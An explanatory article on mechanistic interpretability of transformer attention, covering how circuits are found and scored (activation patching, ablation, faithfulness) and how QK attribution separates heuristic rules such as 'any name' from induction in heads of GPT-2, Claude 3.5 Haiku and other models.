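# Heuristics that run beside a circuit in transformer attention

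## What is a circuit, and what does it mean for a heuristic to run beside it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of it studies transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A whole model is too large to explain at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small set of parts and connections that produces it. They call this set a circuit.

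Researchers who look more closely often find simpler rules in the same model, called heuristics, such as favouring any name that has already appeared. These heuristics frequently give the right answer too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. The difficulty comes partly from how a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts and partly from how researchers test a circuit.

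### From prompt to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At the end it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. The final vector at a position is therefore:

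final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Attention heads move information from one position to another, and the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process it within each position. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, so 144 heads write into the sum.

An attention head does two separate jobs. It determines which positions to read from by giving each position up to the current one a number, the attention score, and turning those scores into shares of attention with another softmax. It also determines what information to copy from those positions and adds it to the stream at the current position. A head that copies names will copy "Mary" or "John" depending on which one it attends to, so an account of why it copied "Mary" has to explain its scores, which are themselves sums of smaller contributions.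 The heads in a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues stress that their outputs simply add, so a behaviour need not come from a single source.

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers mostly measure performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts and found an average logit difference of 3.56. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was 49%, because many words other than the two names could also follow.

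Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over probability, in part because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. The logit difference, which is the usual measure, can also miss some heuristics. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. A rule that favours any name could therefore help the model produce a name instead of "the" without changing the logit difference.

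### How researchers find and test a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common workflow for finding a circuit. Researchers choose a task and build a dataset of prompts to represent it. They treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and score each edge by how much the model's output depends on it. They average the scores over all the prompts and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the behaviour, generally 80% or more. Then they try to interpret the edges that remain.

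The scores are based on interventions inside the model, and the basic one is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda describe a version with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with the output stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

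What patching can detect depends on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, whereas swapping the English sentence for an Italian one finds the parts that track the language. Patching misses components that respond in the same way to both prompts, however much they contribute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, says that the choice of comparison prompt largely defines the task.

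Once they have a candidate circuit, researchers check it by leaving the circuit alone and ablating everything else, that is, replacing the output of every other component with something uninformative. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component had on a different prompt.

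Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, taken here over sentences with three unrelated names. They found that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed background. After mean ablation, a head's output can still indicate that some name belongs in a position, but no longer which name.

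Mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. This is useful for setting aside generic grammar processing. But a heuristic with the same output on every prompt can survive the ablation of the components that implement it, and the circuit's score then includes an effect the circuit did not produce. Miller and colleagues tested several published circuits and found that their faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to ablate.

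The usual score is faithfulness, the share of the model's task behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the following formula, which Mueller and colleagues later adopted:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of performance, normally the average logit difference. C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, "full" is the untouched model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit performs the same as the empty model, and a score of 1 means it performs the same as the full model.

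Faithfulness on IOI can be calculated from figures in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). The full model's logit difference was 3.55. It fell to −3.55 when the outputs of all attention heads were replaced by their outputs on prompts with the subject's name swapped, so the wrong name now had the higher logit by the same margin. A circuit published in 2022 had a logit difference of 4.11, so its faithfulness is (4.11 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or about 1.08. A hundred randomly sampled circuits averaged −1.97, which gives a faithfulness of about 0.22.

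Rai and colleagues note that a score above 1 is legitimate. It means the circuit outperforms the whole model, which can happen when the ablation disables components that were pushing against the right answer. A circuit that scores 1.08 describes what the model does no better than one that scores 0.92, since both are 0.08 away from matching the model's performance.

The result also depends on the formula. According to Miller and colleagues, the original IOI work divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. Calculated this way, the same figures give 116% for the published circuit and −55% for the random ones. Neither formula shows whether the circuit is complete, meaning that it includes every component the model uses for the task, so completeness needs a separate test.

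### Heuristics and core circuits

A heuristic here is a rule that uses only part of the information the task requires and gives the right answer on many inputs but not all. The core circuit carries out the rule that solves the task in general.

The sentence "Aunt Sally baked a cake, and everyone thanked Aunt" should continue with "Sally". The general rule, called induction, is to find the earlier occurrence of the current token, "Aunt", and copy whatever followed it. A simpler rule is to copy any name that has already appeared. Both rules give "Sally" here because only one name has appeared.

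If the sentence is changed to "Aunt Sally baked a cake for Tom, and everyone thanked Aunt", induction still gives "Sally". The simpler rule supports Sally and Tom equally, and a variant that prefers the most recent name gives "Tom". To use invented numbers, if the simpler rule adds 2 to the logit of each name and induction adds 3 to Sally's alone, Sally ends on 5 and Tom on 2. The difference of 3 comes entirely from induction, but the simpler rule still supplied two fifths of Sally's score and helped raise it above the scores of words that are not names. If a researcher removed induction, the model would be left with a tie on this sentence but would probably still complete the first one correctly. A researcher who tested only sentences like the first could not distinguish the two rules.

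Heuristics of this kind occur in trained models. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studies BERT, an older language model from Google, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut for this task is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. It works on much ordinary test data but fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

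Pruning the model produced many different subnetworks. With 70% of the components removed, they still reached 74–76% accuracy on ordinary data but failed almost completely on the trick sentence pairs. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, and four of those attended to words that occur in both sentences.

In BERT, the nine heads that implement the heuristic are also part of the general solution. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed these heads from the full model, its performance on the trick pairs dropped sharply, because the heads that handle such pairs take the heuristic heads' outputs as input. To claim that a heuristic runs beside a core circuit, one therefore has to show that the circuit can work without the heuristic's output.

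### Four ways for rules to act in parallel

Even where two rules are separate, the statement that they run in parallel can describe four different arrangements.

Several rules may contribute to a single head's attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt about visiting an Aunt Sally. It found that the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a preference for name tokens of any kind with a preference for the names of aunts and uncles. The evidence is a breakdown of one head's score at one position, which shows why the attention went where it did but not how much that head contributed to the answer.

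Several heads may also affect the logits on the same prompt. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the correct name to the output and two that lower the logits of the names they attend to, so the prediction depends on their combined effect. Researchers establish this by measuring each head's direct effect on the logits. Three heads may all follow the same rule, so there may be fewer rules than heads.

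A model may use different mechanisms for different prompts of the same task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found that they fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 the circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M, another small model, it depended on finer details of wording. These mechanisms are all in the model's weights, but they need not operate on the same prompt.

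A component's contribution may show only after a researcher removes another component. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that move the right name to the output only after the usual heads are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, whose output is on when at least one input is on. Removing the usual heads therefore changes the result little, which makes them look less important than they are.

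These arrangements can produce identical measurements, so each needs its own evidence. If two heads each add 1 to the logit difference on average over a dataset, they may both add 1 on every prompt, or each may add 2 on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Only measurements on individual prompts can separate the two cases. Similarly, when a behaviour survives an ablation, a second route may have been running all along, or it may have started up in response to the ablation. Telling these apart requires measuring the second route in the intact model.

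A recent dispute over redundancy depends on this distinction. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that overlap by only 4.1%, each of which solves IOI with 100% accuracy when every other connection is set to zero. They argue that such mechanisms coexist in normal operation and are therefore different from backups. The zeroing test shows that each set is sufficient by itself, but it doesn't show whether the intact model uses both for the same sentence.

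A single prompt can also involve more than one arrangement. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature in the Aunt Sally example, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They hypothesize that later heads otherwise compensate by attending where they previously had not. The freezing experiment revealed this apparent compensation between heads, which the earlier breakdown of the scores had not shown, although it had revealed two rules within the same heads.

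## How can one attention head follow several rules at once?

An attention head can follow several rules at once because the single score it gives each earlier position is made up of parts. Each part comes from a different match between the current position and the earlier one, and can act as a separate rule. By listing these parts with a method called QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found two rules in the heads that carry "Sally" forward in the Aunt Sally prompt.

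### From one score to a list of rules

The letters Q and K stand for query and key. A head turns the activity at the current position into a query vector and the activity at each earlier position into a key vector, using two matrices of learned weights. The score for an earlier position is the dot product of the query and that position's key: the head multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If x is the activity at the current position, y is the activity at the earlier one, and W is the two weight matrices combined into one, then:

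score = x · W y

This formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x when y is fixed and in y when x is fixed. So if x is the sum of two pieces, the score is the sum of the two pieces' separate scores.

The next step is to write x and y as sums of features. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It adds the same fixed vector, the bias, every time, and it never reproduces the activity perfectly, so some error remains:

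x = features at the current position + bias + error

y = features at the earlier position + bias + error

Multiplying these out gives a separate term for every pairing of a part of x with a part of y. For a feature i at the current position (the query side) and a feature j at the earlier one (the key side), the term is:

term(i, j) = strength of i × strength of j × weight of the pair

The feature strengths depend on the prompt, while the weight for each pair of features comes from W, which is fixed after training. If either feature is absent, the term is zero. Each term therefore works as a small rule: when the current token has feature i, the score of any earlier token with feature j changes by the value of the term.

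The terms add up to the score exactly, but 50 active features at each position would give 2,500 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues therefore sort the terms by size and read the largest.

Some terms in a head's attention score are negative. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and found two groups of heads that respond to the pairing of the fruit with the color. The banana and yellow features together raised the score in "concordance heads" and lowered it in "discordance heads". With "red" in place of "yellow", the effects were reversed. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

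### Standing preferences and independent rules

The query-side bias is the same for every current token, so a term that pairs it with a key-side feature gives the head a standing preference, raising the score of every earlier token that has the feature. Kamath and colleagues found a standing preference for name tokens in the heads they examined on a prompt about an Aunt Mary Sue, and one for correct answers in heads that the model uses on multiple-choice questions.

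The opposite pairing, a query-side feature with the key-side bias, has no such effect in the simplest kind of attention. It adds the same amount to the score of every earlier position, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something close to a standing preference by splitting up a model's weights instead of its activity. They divided each weight matrix into simple pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. In the second attention layer of their small model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, one piece of the query weights mattered on 96.7% of tokens. Together with a key piece that mattered on 99.8% of tokens, it produced attention to the most recent tokens. It also produced attention to the boundaries of phrases and lines when paired with another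 key piece, which mattered on 16% of tokens and responded mostly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks.

Both pairings were active in the head that most researchers would label the model's "previous token head". That head gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and the label does not describe the rest.

Two large terms in a list can also come from a single rule that responds to either of two features on each side, rather than from two rules. To tell the difference, one can arrange the terms in a table, with a row for each query-side feature and a column for each key-side feature, and check its rank. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, so the table is one condition on the query side multiplied by one condition on the key side. If such a table has two large entries in different rows and columns, the other two entries where those rows and columns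 cross must also be non-zero.

The Mary Sue prompt did not fit that pattern. The feature for "Mary" paired strongly with the feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for names of aunts and uncles paired strongly with itself. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong terms for the crossed pairs. The table therefore has a rank of at least 2, and each match raises the score whether or not the other is present.

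### Rules add in the score but multiply in the attention

A head's output depends on the share of attention it gives each token. Softmax computes these shares from the scores by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. When two rules each add to a token's score, their combined effect on its share can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

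Suppose a prompt has 22 tokens, two of which are the names Sally and Tom. One rule, "any name", adds 3 to each name's score. A second rule, "aunt's name", adds 2 to Sally's score only. The other 20 tokens score 0. These numbers are invented and leave out the scaling that real heads apply to scores before softmax.

| Rules in operation | Sally's score | Tom's score | Attention to Sally | Attention to Tom | Attention to the other 20 tokens |
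|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 3 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| "Any name" only | 3 | 3 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.2% |
| "Aunt's name" only | 2 | 0 | 26.0% | 3.5% | 70.4% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.9% |

Before the weights are divided by their total, the "any name" rule multiplies Sally's weight by e³, or about 20, and the "aunt's name" rule multiplies it by e², or about 7.4. Together they multiply it by about 148.

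Removing the "aunt's name" rule lowers the attention on Sally by 45 percentage points, and removing "any name" lowers it by 53. Those drops add up to 98 points, but removing both rules lowers the attention by only 74. Each rule's effect depends on whether the other is present, so neither drop is the share of attention that the rule caused. For example, "any name" adds 29 points on its own and 53 when "aunt's name" is already there.

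A rule that treats two candidates alike can still affect the choice between them. In the example, "any name" gives Sally and Tom the same bonus, but adding it to "aunt's name" increases Sally's lead over Tom in attention from about 23 points to 68, because it takes attention away from the other 20 tokens and most of it goes to Sally. If this head copies the names it attends to, the neutral rule will increase the logit difference between them, which it would not do in a head of its own.

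### What the attention was used for

A head may attend strongly to a token without copying anything that affects the answer, so Kamath and colleagues combine QK attribution with a second measure, the head loading.

Head loadings belong to an attribution graph, a diagram in which the nodes are features that were active on one prompt and the links show how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one. Where a link runs between two positions, attention heads must have carried it. For each head in the layer, the loading is:

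head loading = strength of the earlier feature × strength of the later feature × how strongly the head's copying weights turn the first into the second × the head's attention between the two positions

The loadings of all the heads in a layer add up to the part of the link that attention carries. The rest passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream. Researchers can pick the heads with the highest loadings on an important link and examine their QK terms at the two positions the link connects.

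This works only if a link crosses a single layer. Information that crosses several layers can go through a different head in each one or skip some layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip, there are 13 options per layer and 2,197 possible routes across three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the model's activity in features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. However, the contributions passing through MLPs are then no longer linear, and a graph may describe only the prompt it came from.

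### The opposite of "petit"

Kamath and colleagues used both measures on a French prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which asks for the opposite of "small". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "grand". In an earlier attribution graph from the same team, features for "small" fed into features for "large", and the team guessed that certain heads invert the meaning of what they copy. At the time, they could not check this guess or explain why such heads would become active on this prompt.

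The head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried the links from "small" to "large". The QK terms for those heads contained two notable interactions, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that the model mixes at least two mechanisms. To test this, they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side. The model became much less likely to predict "large" in French and started to predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

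This is good evidence that features from both sides contribute to the answer, and that the "opposite" features matter a lot. It is weaker evidence about the relative importance of the two mechanisms. A query-side feature can pair with many key-side features, so suppressing it removes a whole row of the table of terms, and suppressing a key-side feature removes a whole column. Neither intervention isolates one rule. Softmax complicates the comparison further, as in the example with Sally and Tom, where the effect of losing one rule depended on the other. The evidence also comes from only one prompt in one model.

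### What a list of terms leaves out

A list of terms explains the score at one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at all the others. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limitation. Their method gives the terms for every position, but someone has to look through them by hand to find why the head did not attend elsewhere.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same Claude model that attends to the foreign city in a list by lowering the scores of the other cities. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all of them are in one country, when one is actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's query for a country pointed away from its keys for that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of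 −0.47 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated). For cities elsewhere the average was +0.01, so the match between the country and the foreign city explains almost none of the attention. Someone who read only the terms at the foreign city would therefore miss the rule.

Some methods account for the competition for attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies softmax to the scores that a head would give to pairs of features, to find which key-side features would get the most attention. This simulates competition among all the features in the dictionary, whereas on a real prompt the competition is among the tokens present. Franco and colleagues' method uses the actual tokens. It removes contributions to a head's input one at a time, starting with the most important, and recalculates the head's attention over all positions after each removal. It stops when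 attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Replacing an earlier version's linear approximation with softmax, and defining the contributions more precisely, reduced the average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small from 205 components to 85.

The weight of a feature pair can also change with the distance between the two tokens. This happens in the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on where they are in the text. A rule can then be strong for neighbouring tokens and weak or negative for tokens further apart. Bushnaq and colleagues include the distance in their calculation. In their model, the pair of pieces responsible for attention to recent tokens was strongest at short distances, while the pair responsible for phrase and line boundaries tended to be strongest further back.

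The autoencoder's error appears on both the query and key sides, so it pairs with every feature, with the bias and with itself. These terms are part of the attention score, but nobody can say what they represent.

The list of rules also depends on the dictionary. One dictionary might have separate features for "name" and "aunt", while another might have a single feature for "aunt's name". The scores would be identical, but the first dictionary would show two rules and the second only one. Rank has the same problem, since a table with only one feature on each side has rank 1 by definition. To show that two rules are independent, it helps to change what one rule responds to, keep what the other responds to fixed, and see where the attention goes.

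### Other ways to divide a score

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the directions in queries and keys that a head uses to match a particular property. Their method needs no dictionary, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance. They pair each of many queries with one key that matches it in that property and one that does not. For each pair, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a matrix. They average these matrices separately for the matching and non-matching pairs, then subtract one average from the other. If the keys differ only in the chosen property, everything else cancels, and the difference shows which directions the head uses to match it.

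Lee and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask which box holds, for example, the jam. A head can find the answer by the identity of the object (jam) or by its place in the list (second). They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, and found directions for both rules within individual heads. They then swapped the relevant parts of the keys between the correct box and a randomly chosen one. Swapping the parts for either rule moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping the parts for both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

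Each rule was changed separately, which is stronger evidence for two rules in one head than a list of terms alone. Rank is also a poor count of rules, because matching by order usually took 2 or 3 dimensions and matching by identity took 9 or 10, even though each is one rule in ordinary language.

Lee and colleagues also divided the scores into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In the example they show, order and identity don't fully explain the score. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever rule the researcher removes first. In experiments with small artificial heads, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough room to represent the two properties separately.

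Singular-vector methods start from the head's weights and don't need a dictionary or a list of properties. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular value decomposition to split the combined query-key matrix of each head in GPT-2 small into 64 parts. Each part has one direction on the query side and one on the key side, and contributes one term to the attention score. On IOI prompts, they discarded the largest set of terms that together added nothing to the score. That usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only 2 or 3.

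The terms come without labels, and their directions must be at right angles to one another, which the directions of meaningful features need not be. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that singular vectors tend to line up with features anyway. Part of their evidence comes from a toy model in which both are visible. The results on real models are mixed. Franco and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of the contributions their method found on IOI prompts, then tested whether the descriptions picked out the right contexts better than chance. In GPT-2 small, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The paper also cites 2025 work by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi in which a single head carried out several independent computations at once.

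All of these methods describe a head's scores on particular inputs. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict a head's output on new text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and searched for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. In a typical rule, the output feature activates when "If" appears earlier and the current token is "then". About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though results were poorer in later layers.

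Friedman and colleagues predict that a feature is active if any one rule on their list applies, without adding up the rules' strengths. They acknowledge that a real score may depend on a balance of positive and negative pairs. They also found rules that work through competition. One output feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but it weakens if the word "twitter" appears in the text, because that word draws attention away. Of the inputs that fit one of their simple patterns, between 5% and 25% also contained a distracting token of this kind.

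Luger and colleagues built HeadVis mainly to show what a head does across a wide range of text, though it also calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku turned out to have three unrelated behaviours. It links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which is split into the tokens "1" and "776", joins the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one. A study of a single prompt would find at most one or two of them. These rules apply to different tokens, unlike the two rules that together raise the score of "Sally".

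The same head's QK terms suggest a broader rule than the head follows. In the case of years, the terms paired a feature for the token "1" with features for the three digits that follow, which would cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

It remains unclear how many separate rules a typical head contains. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild heads' attention from simple pairs, each made of one query-side feature and one key-side feature that interact only with each other. They could not closely match the real attention patterns with a reasonably small number of active pairs, and suspected that such pairs might not be enough. They describe these results as preliminary.

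A rule may also be spread across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece that is almost always on, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the layer's heads that had attended to them strongly. In that layer, any one head's score contains only part of the rule.

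## What do attention heads look for when a model repeats an earlier name?

Induction is the usual explanation for how a language model repeats a name from earlier in its prompt. The model finds the last place the current token appeared and copies whatever followed it. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described how two attention heads can do this in very small models. Later studies found that such heads also respond to looser cues, such as whether a token is a name.

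### The textbook account of induction

Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". In the textbook account, two heads work together to continue it with "Sally":

- A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. At "Sally", it records that the preceding token was "Aunt".
- An induction head in a later layer acts at the second "Aunt". Its query matches any position where the preceding token was "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and raises that token's logit.

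*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model with one layer cannot form an induction head, because an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The rule works for any two tokens, not only names like "Sally", and Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads relies on this. They show the model the same sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict it. They chose random tokens to exclude heads that simply copy whichever earlier tokens would fit well next.

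Many heads in one model can pass a test of this kind. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted the heads that gave the correct token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, and found 13–15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a separate component for copying had only 4 such heads and copied better, so good copying doesn't require spreading the work across so many heads.

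Random tokens contain no names, titles or family relationships, so a head that also responds to those things will still pass the test. Passing shows that the head can do induction, but not why it attended to "Sally" in an ordinary sentence.

### Two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues traced both steps on the Aunt Sally prompt. As the textbook account predicts, most of the links from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" turned an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and one group of heads carried nearly all of the strong links.

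These heads attended to "Aunt" mostly because "first name" features on the query side matched "title preceding name" features on the key side, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". A pure previous-token head would instead attend to the preceding position whatever the two tokens were. Position probably matters here too, since in a text with several titled names "Sally" should attend to the nearest title. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for future work.

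*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar finding for GPT-2. It splits the model's weights into components and examines the clearest previous-token head in the IOI circuit. When that head attended from "went" to "John", one of the strongest matches was between a component for following a name and a component for names. The information it copied from "John" included one component for that name and another for names in general, so a later head could in principle match on either.

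At the second "Aunt", Claude's heads use two rules, one that matches any name and one that matches the names of aunts or uncles. Neither is quite the textbook rule. The aunt-and-uncle rule is closer, but if its feature works as its label suggests, it would also respond to "Tom" in "Uncle Tom".

### Suppressing the aunt-and-uncle match

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues picked the 3–10% of heads that contributed most to the link between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". In those heads, they scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only when calculating the attention score, so the information available for copying stayed the same.

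The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. "Sally" was still a name, so the any-name rule should have favoured it. The simplest reading is that this rule was present but could not do the task alone. The replacement answers fit this reading, because the word "Aunt" is enough to suggest a typical aunt's name. The model still gave the right kind of answer and lost only the information about which aunt the text had mentioned.

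The strength of this conclusion depends on how far the feature was turned down. Kamath and colleagues describe the intervention both as removing the feature and as steering it negatively. Removing the feature takes its term out of the attention score and leaves the any-name bonus intact, while steering it negatively turns the term into a penalty that can cancel the bonus. In the invented example with Sally and Tom, removing the "aunt's name" rule left Sally with 33% of the attention, but reversing it would leave her with about 6%. If copying stops only when the feature is reversed, the any-name rule may have been strong enough to sustain copying without it.

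The experiment also does not show how much the any-name rule contributed in the intact model. Measuring that would require the opposite intervention, suppressing the general name features at "Sally" while keeping the aunt-and-uncle feature.

### Aunt Mary Sue

With a longer name, the heads that Kamath and colleagues examined show textbook induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue", and these heads match the second "Mary" with the token after the first "Mary".

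Two looser rules, a family match between names of aunts and uncles and a general preference for names, independently added to the same scores. They would be less useful than the exact match for finding "Sue", because they probably also raise the score of the first "Mary" in the prompt, which is a name and part of an aunt's name. They can steer attention towards "Mary" and "Sue" and away from the rest of the sentence, but only the exact match favours "Sue" over "Mary". Kamath and colleagues saw several other kinds of interaction in these heads and warn that even this account is greatly simplified.

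### Prompts that would separate the rules

Both prompts mention only one person, so we can't tell from a right answer which rule produced it. If we add a second person, the rules give different results. The table shows which names each rule favours when this longer prompt ends with "Aunt".

| People mentioned earlier | Any name | Name of an aunt or uncle | Token after "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Sally | Sally | Sally | Sally |
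| Aunt Sally and her neighbour Tom | Sally and Tom | Sally | Sally |
| Aunt Sally and Uncle Tom | Sally and Tom | Sally and Tom | Sally |
| Aunt Sally and Aunt Ruth | Sally and Ruth | Sally and Ruth | Sally and Ruth |

When the prompt mentions the neighbour, more attention to "Tom" than to ordinary words would be a sign of the any-name rule. Changing only the neighbour to an uncle would show how much the family match adds. When the prompt mentions two aunts, even exact induction gives a tie, which only something else, such as a preference for the more recent name, can break.

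A head might attend most to whichever name came last, so each prompt should also appear with the names in the opposite order. Experiments should measure attention in the particular heads as well as the model's answer, because the model could answer "Sally" every time if other heads correct for the ones that attend to "Tom".

### How much of an induction head's work is induction?

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied this question quantitatively in a transformer small enough to test closely, with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One head in the first layer looked like a previous-token head, and two in the second layer looked like induction heads.

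Path patching tests a claim about which routes through a model matter. Researchers feed the real text through the routes the claim lists as important and an unrelated text through all the others. They then compare the model's loss with its loss on the real text alone. Loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Path patching is a simpler version of causal scrubbing, an earlier method that can also test claims about what each part of a model computes.

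On their scale, a claim scores 100% if the loss stays the same at every token, and 0% if it does no better than treating the induction heads as unimportant. They started with the textbook account and added routes to it in three stages:

| What the induction heads can use | Share explained |
|---|---|
| The current token, the previous-token head's output and the token to be copied | 28.2% |
| Also what the first-layer heads pass on about these same tokens | 48.6% |
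| Also a window of three recent tokens, in place of one, for the match | 55.2% |
| Also the identity of the token that one induction head attends to | 73.5% |

The rise to 48.6% in the table comes mostly from correcting the account of how information reaches the induction heads, rather than from a new heuristic. Some first-layer heads attend to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads use. The three-token window makes the match stricter, since the head can check whether a longer piece of text is repeating.

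The last addition is for a different rule, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, that treats a token's appearance as evidence that it will appear again. The third version of their account did badly on repeated pieces of names, such as the "Bat" of "Batiste", and on "Newport". They propose that one of the two induction heads attends to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens were repeated in the training text. The head adds this preference to its induction scores before softmax, then copies whatever it attends to.

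On a narrower set of text, where induction helped to predict the next token, the third version left 0.219 of a possible 0.907 in loss unexplained, so it accounted for about 76%. On another, where copying an earlier token helped, whether or not by induction, it left 0.777 of 1.444 unexplained and accounted for only about 46%. The head also attended to particular tokens regardless of the context.

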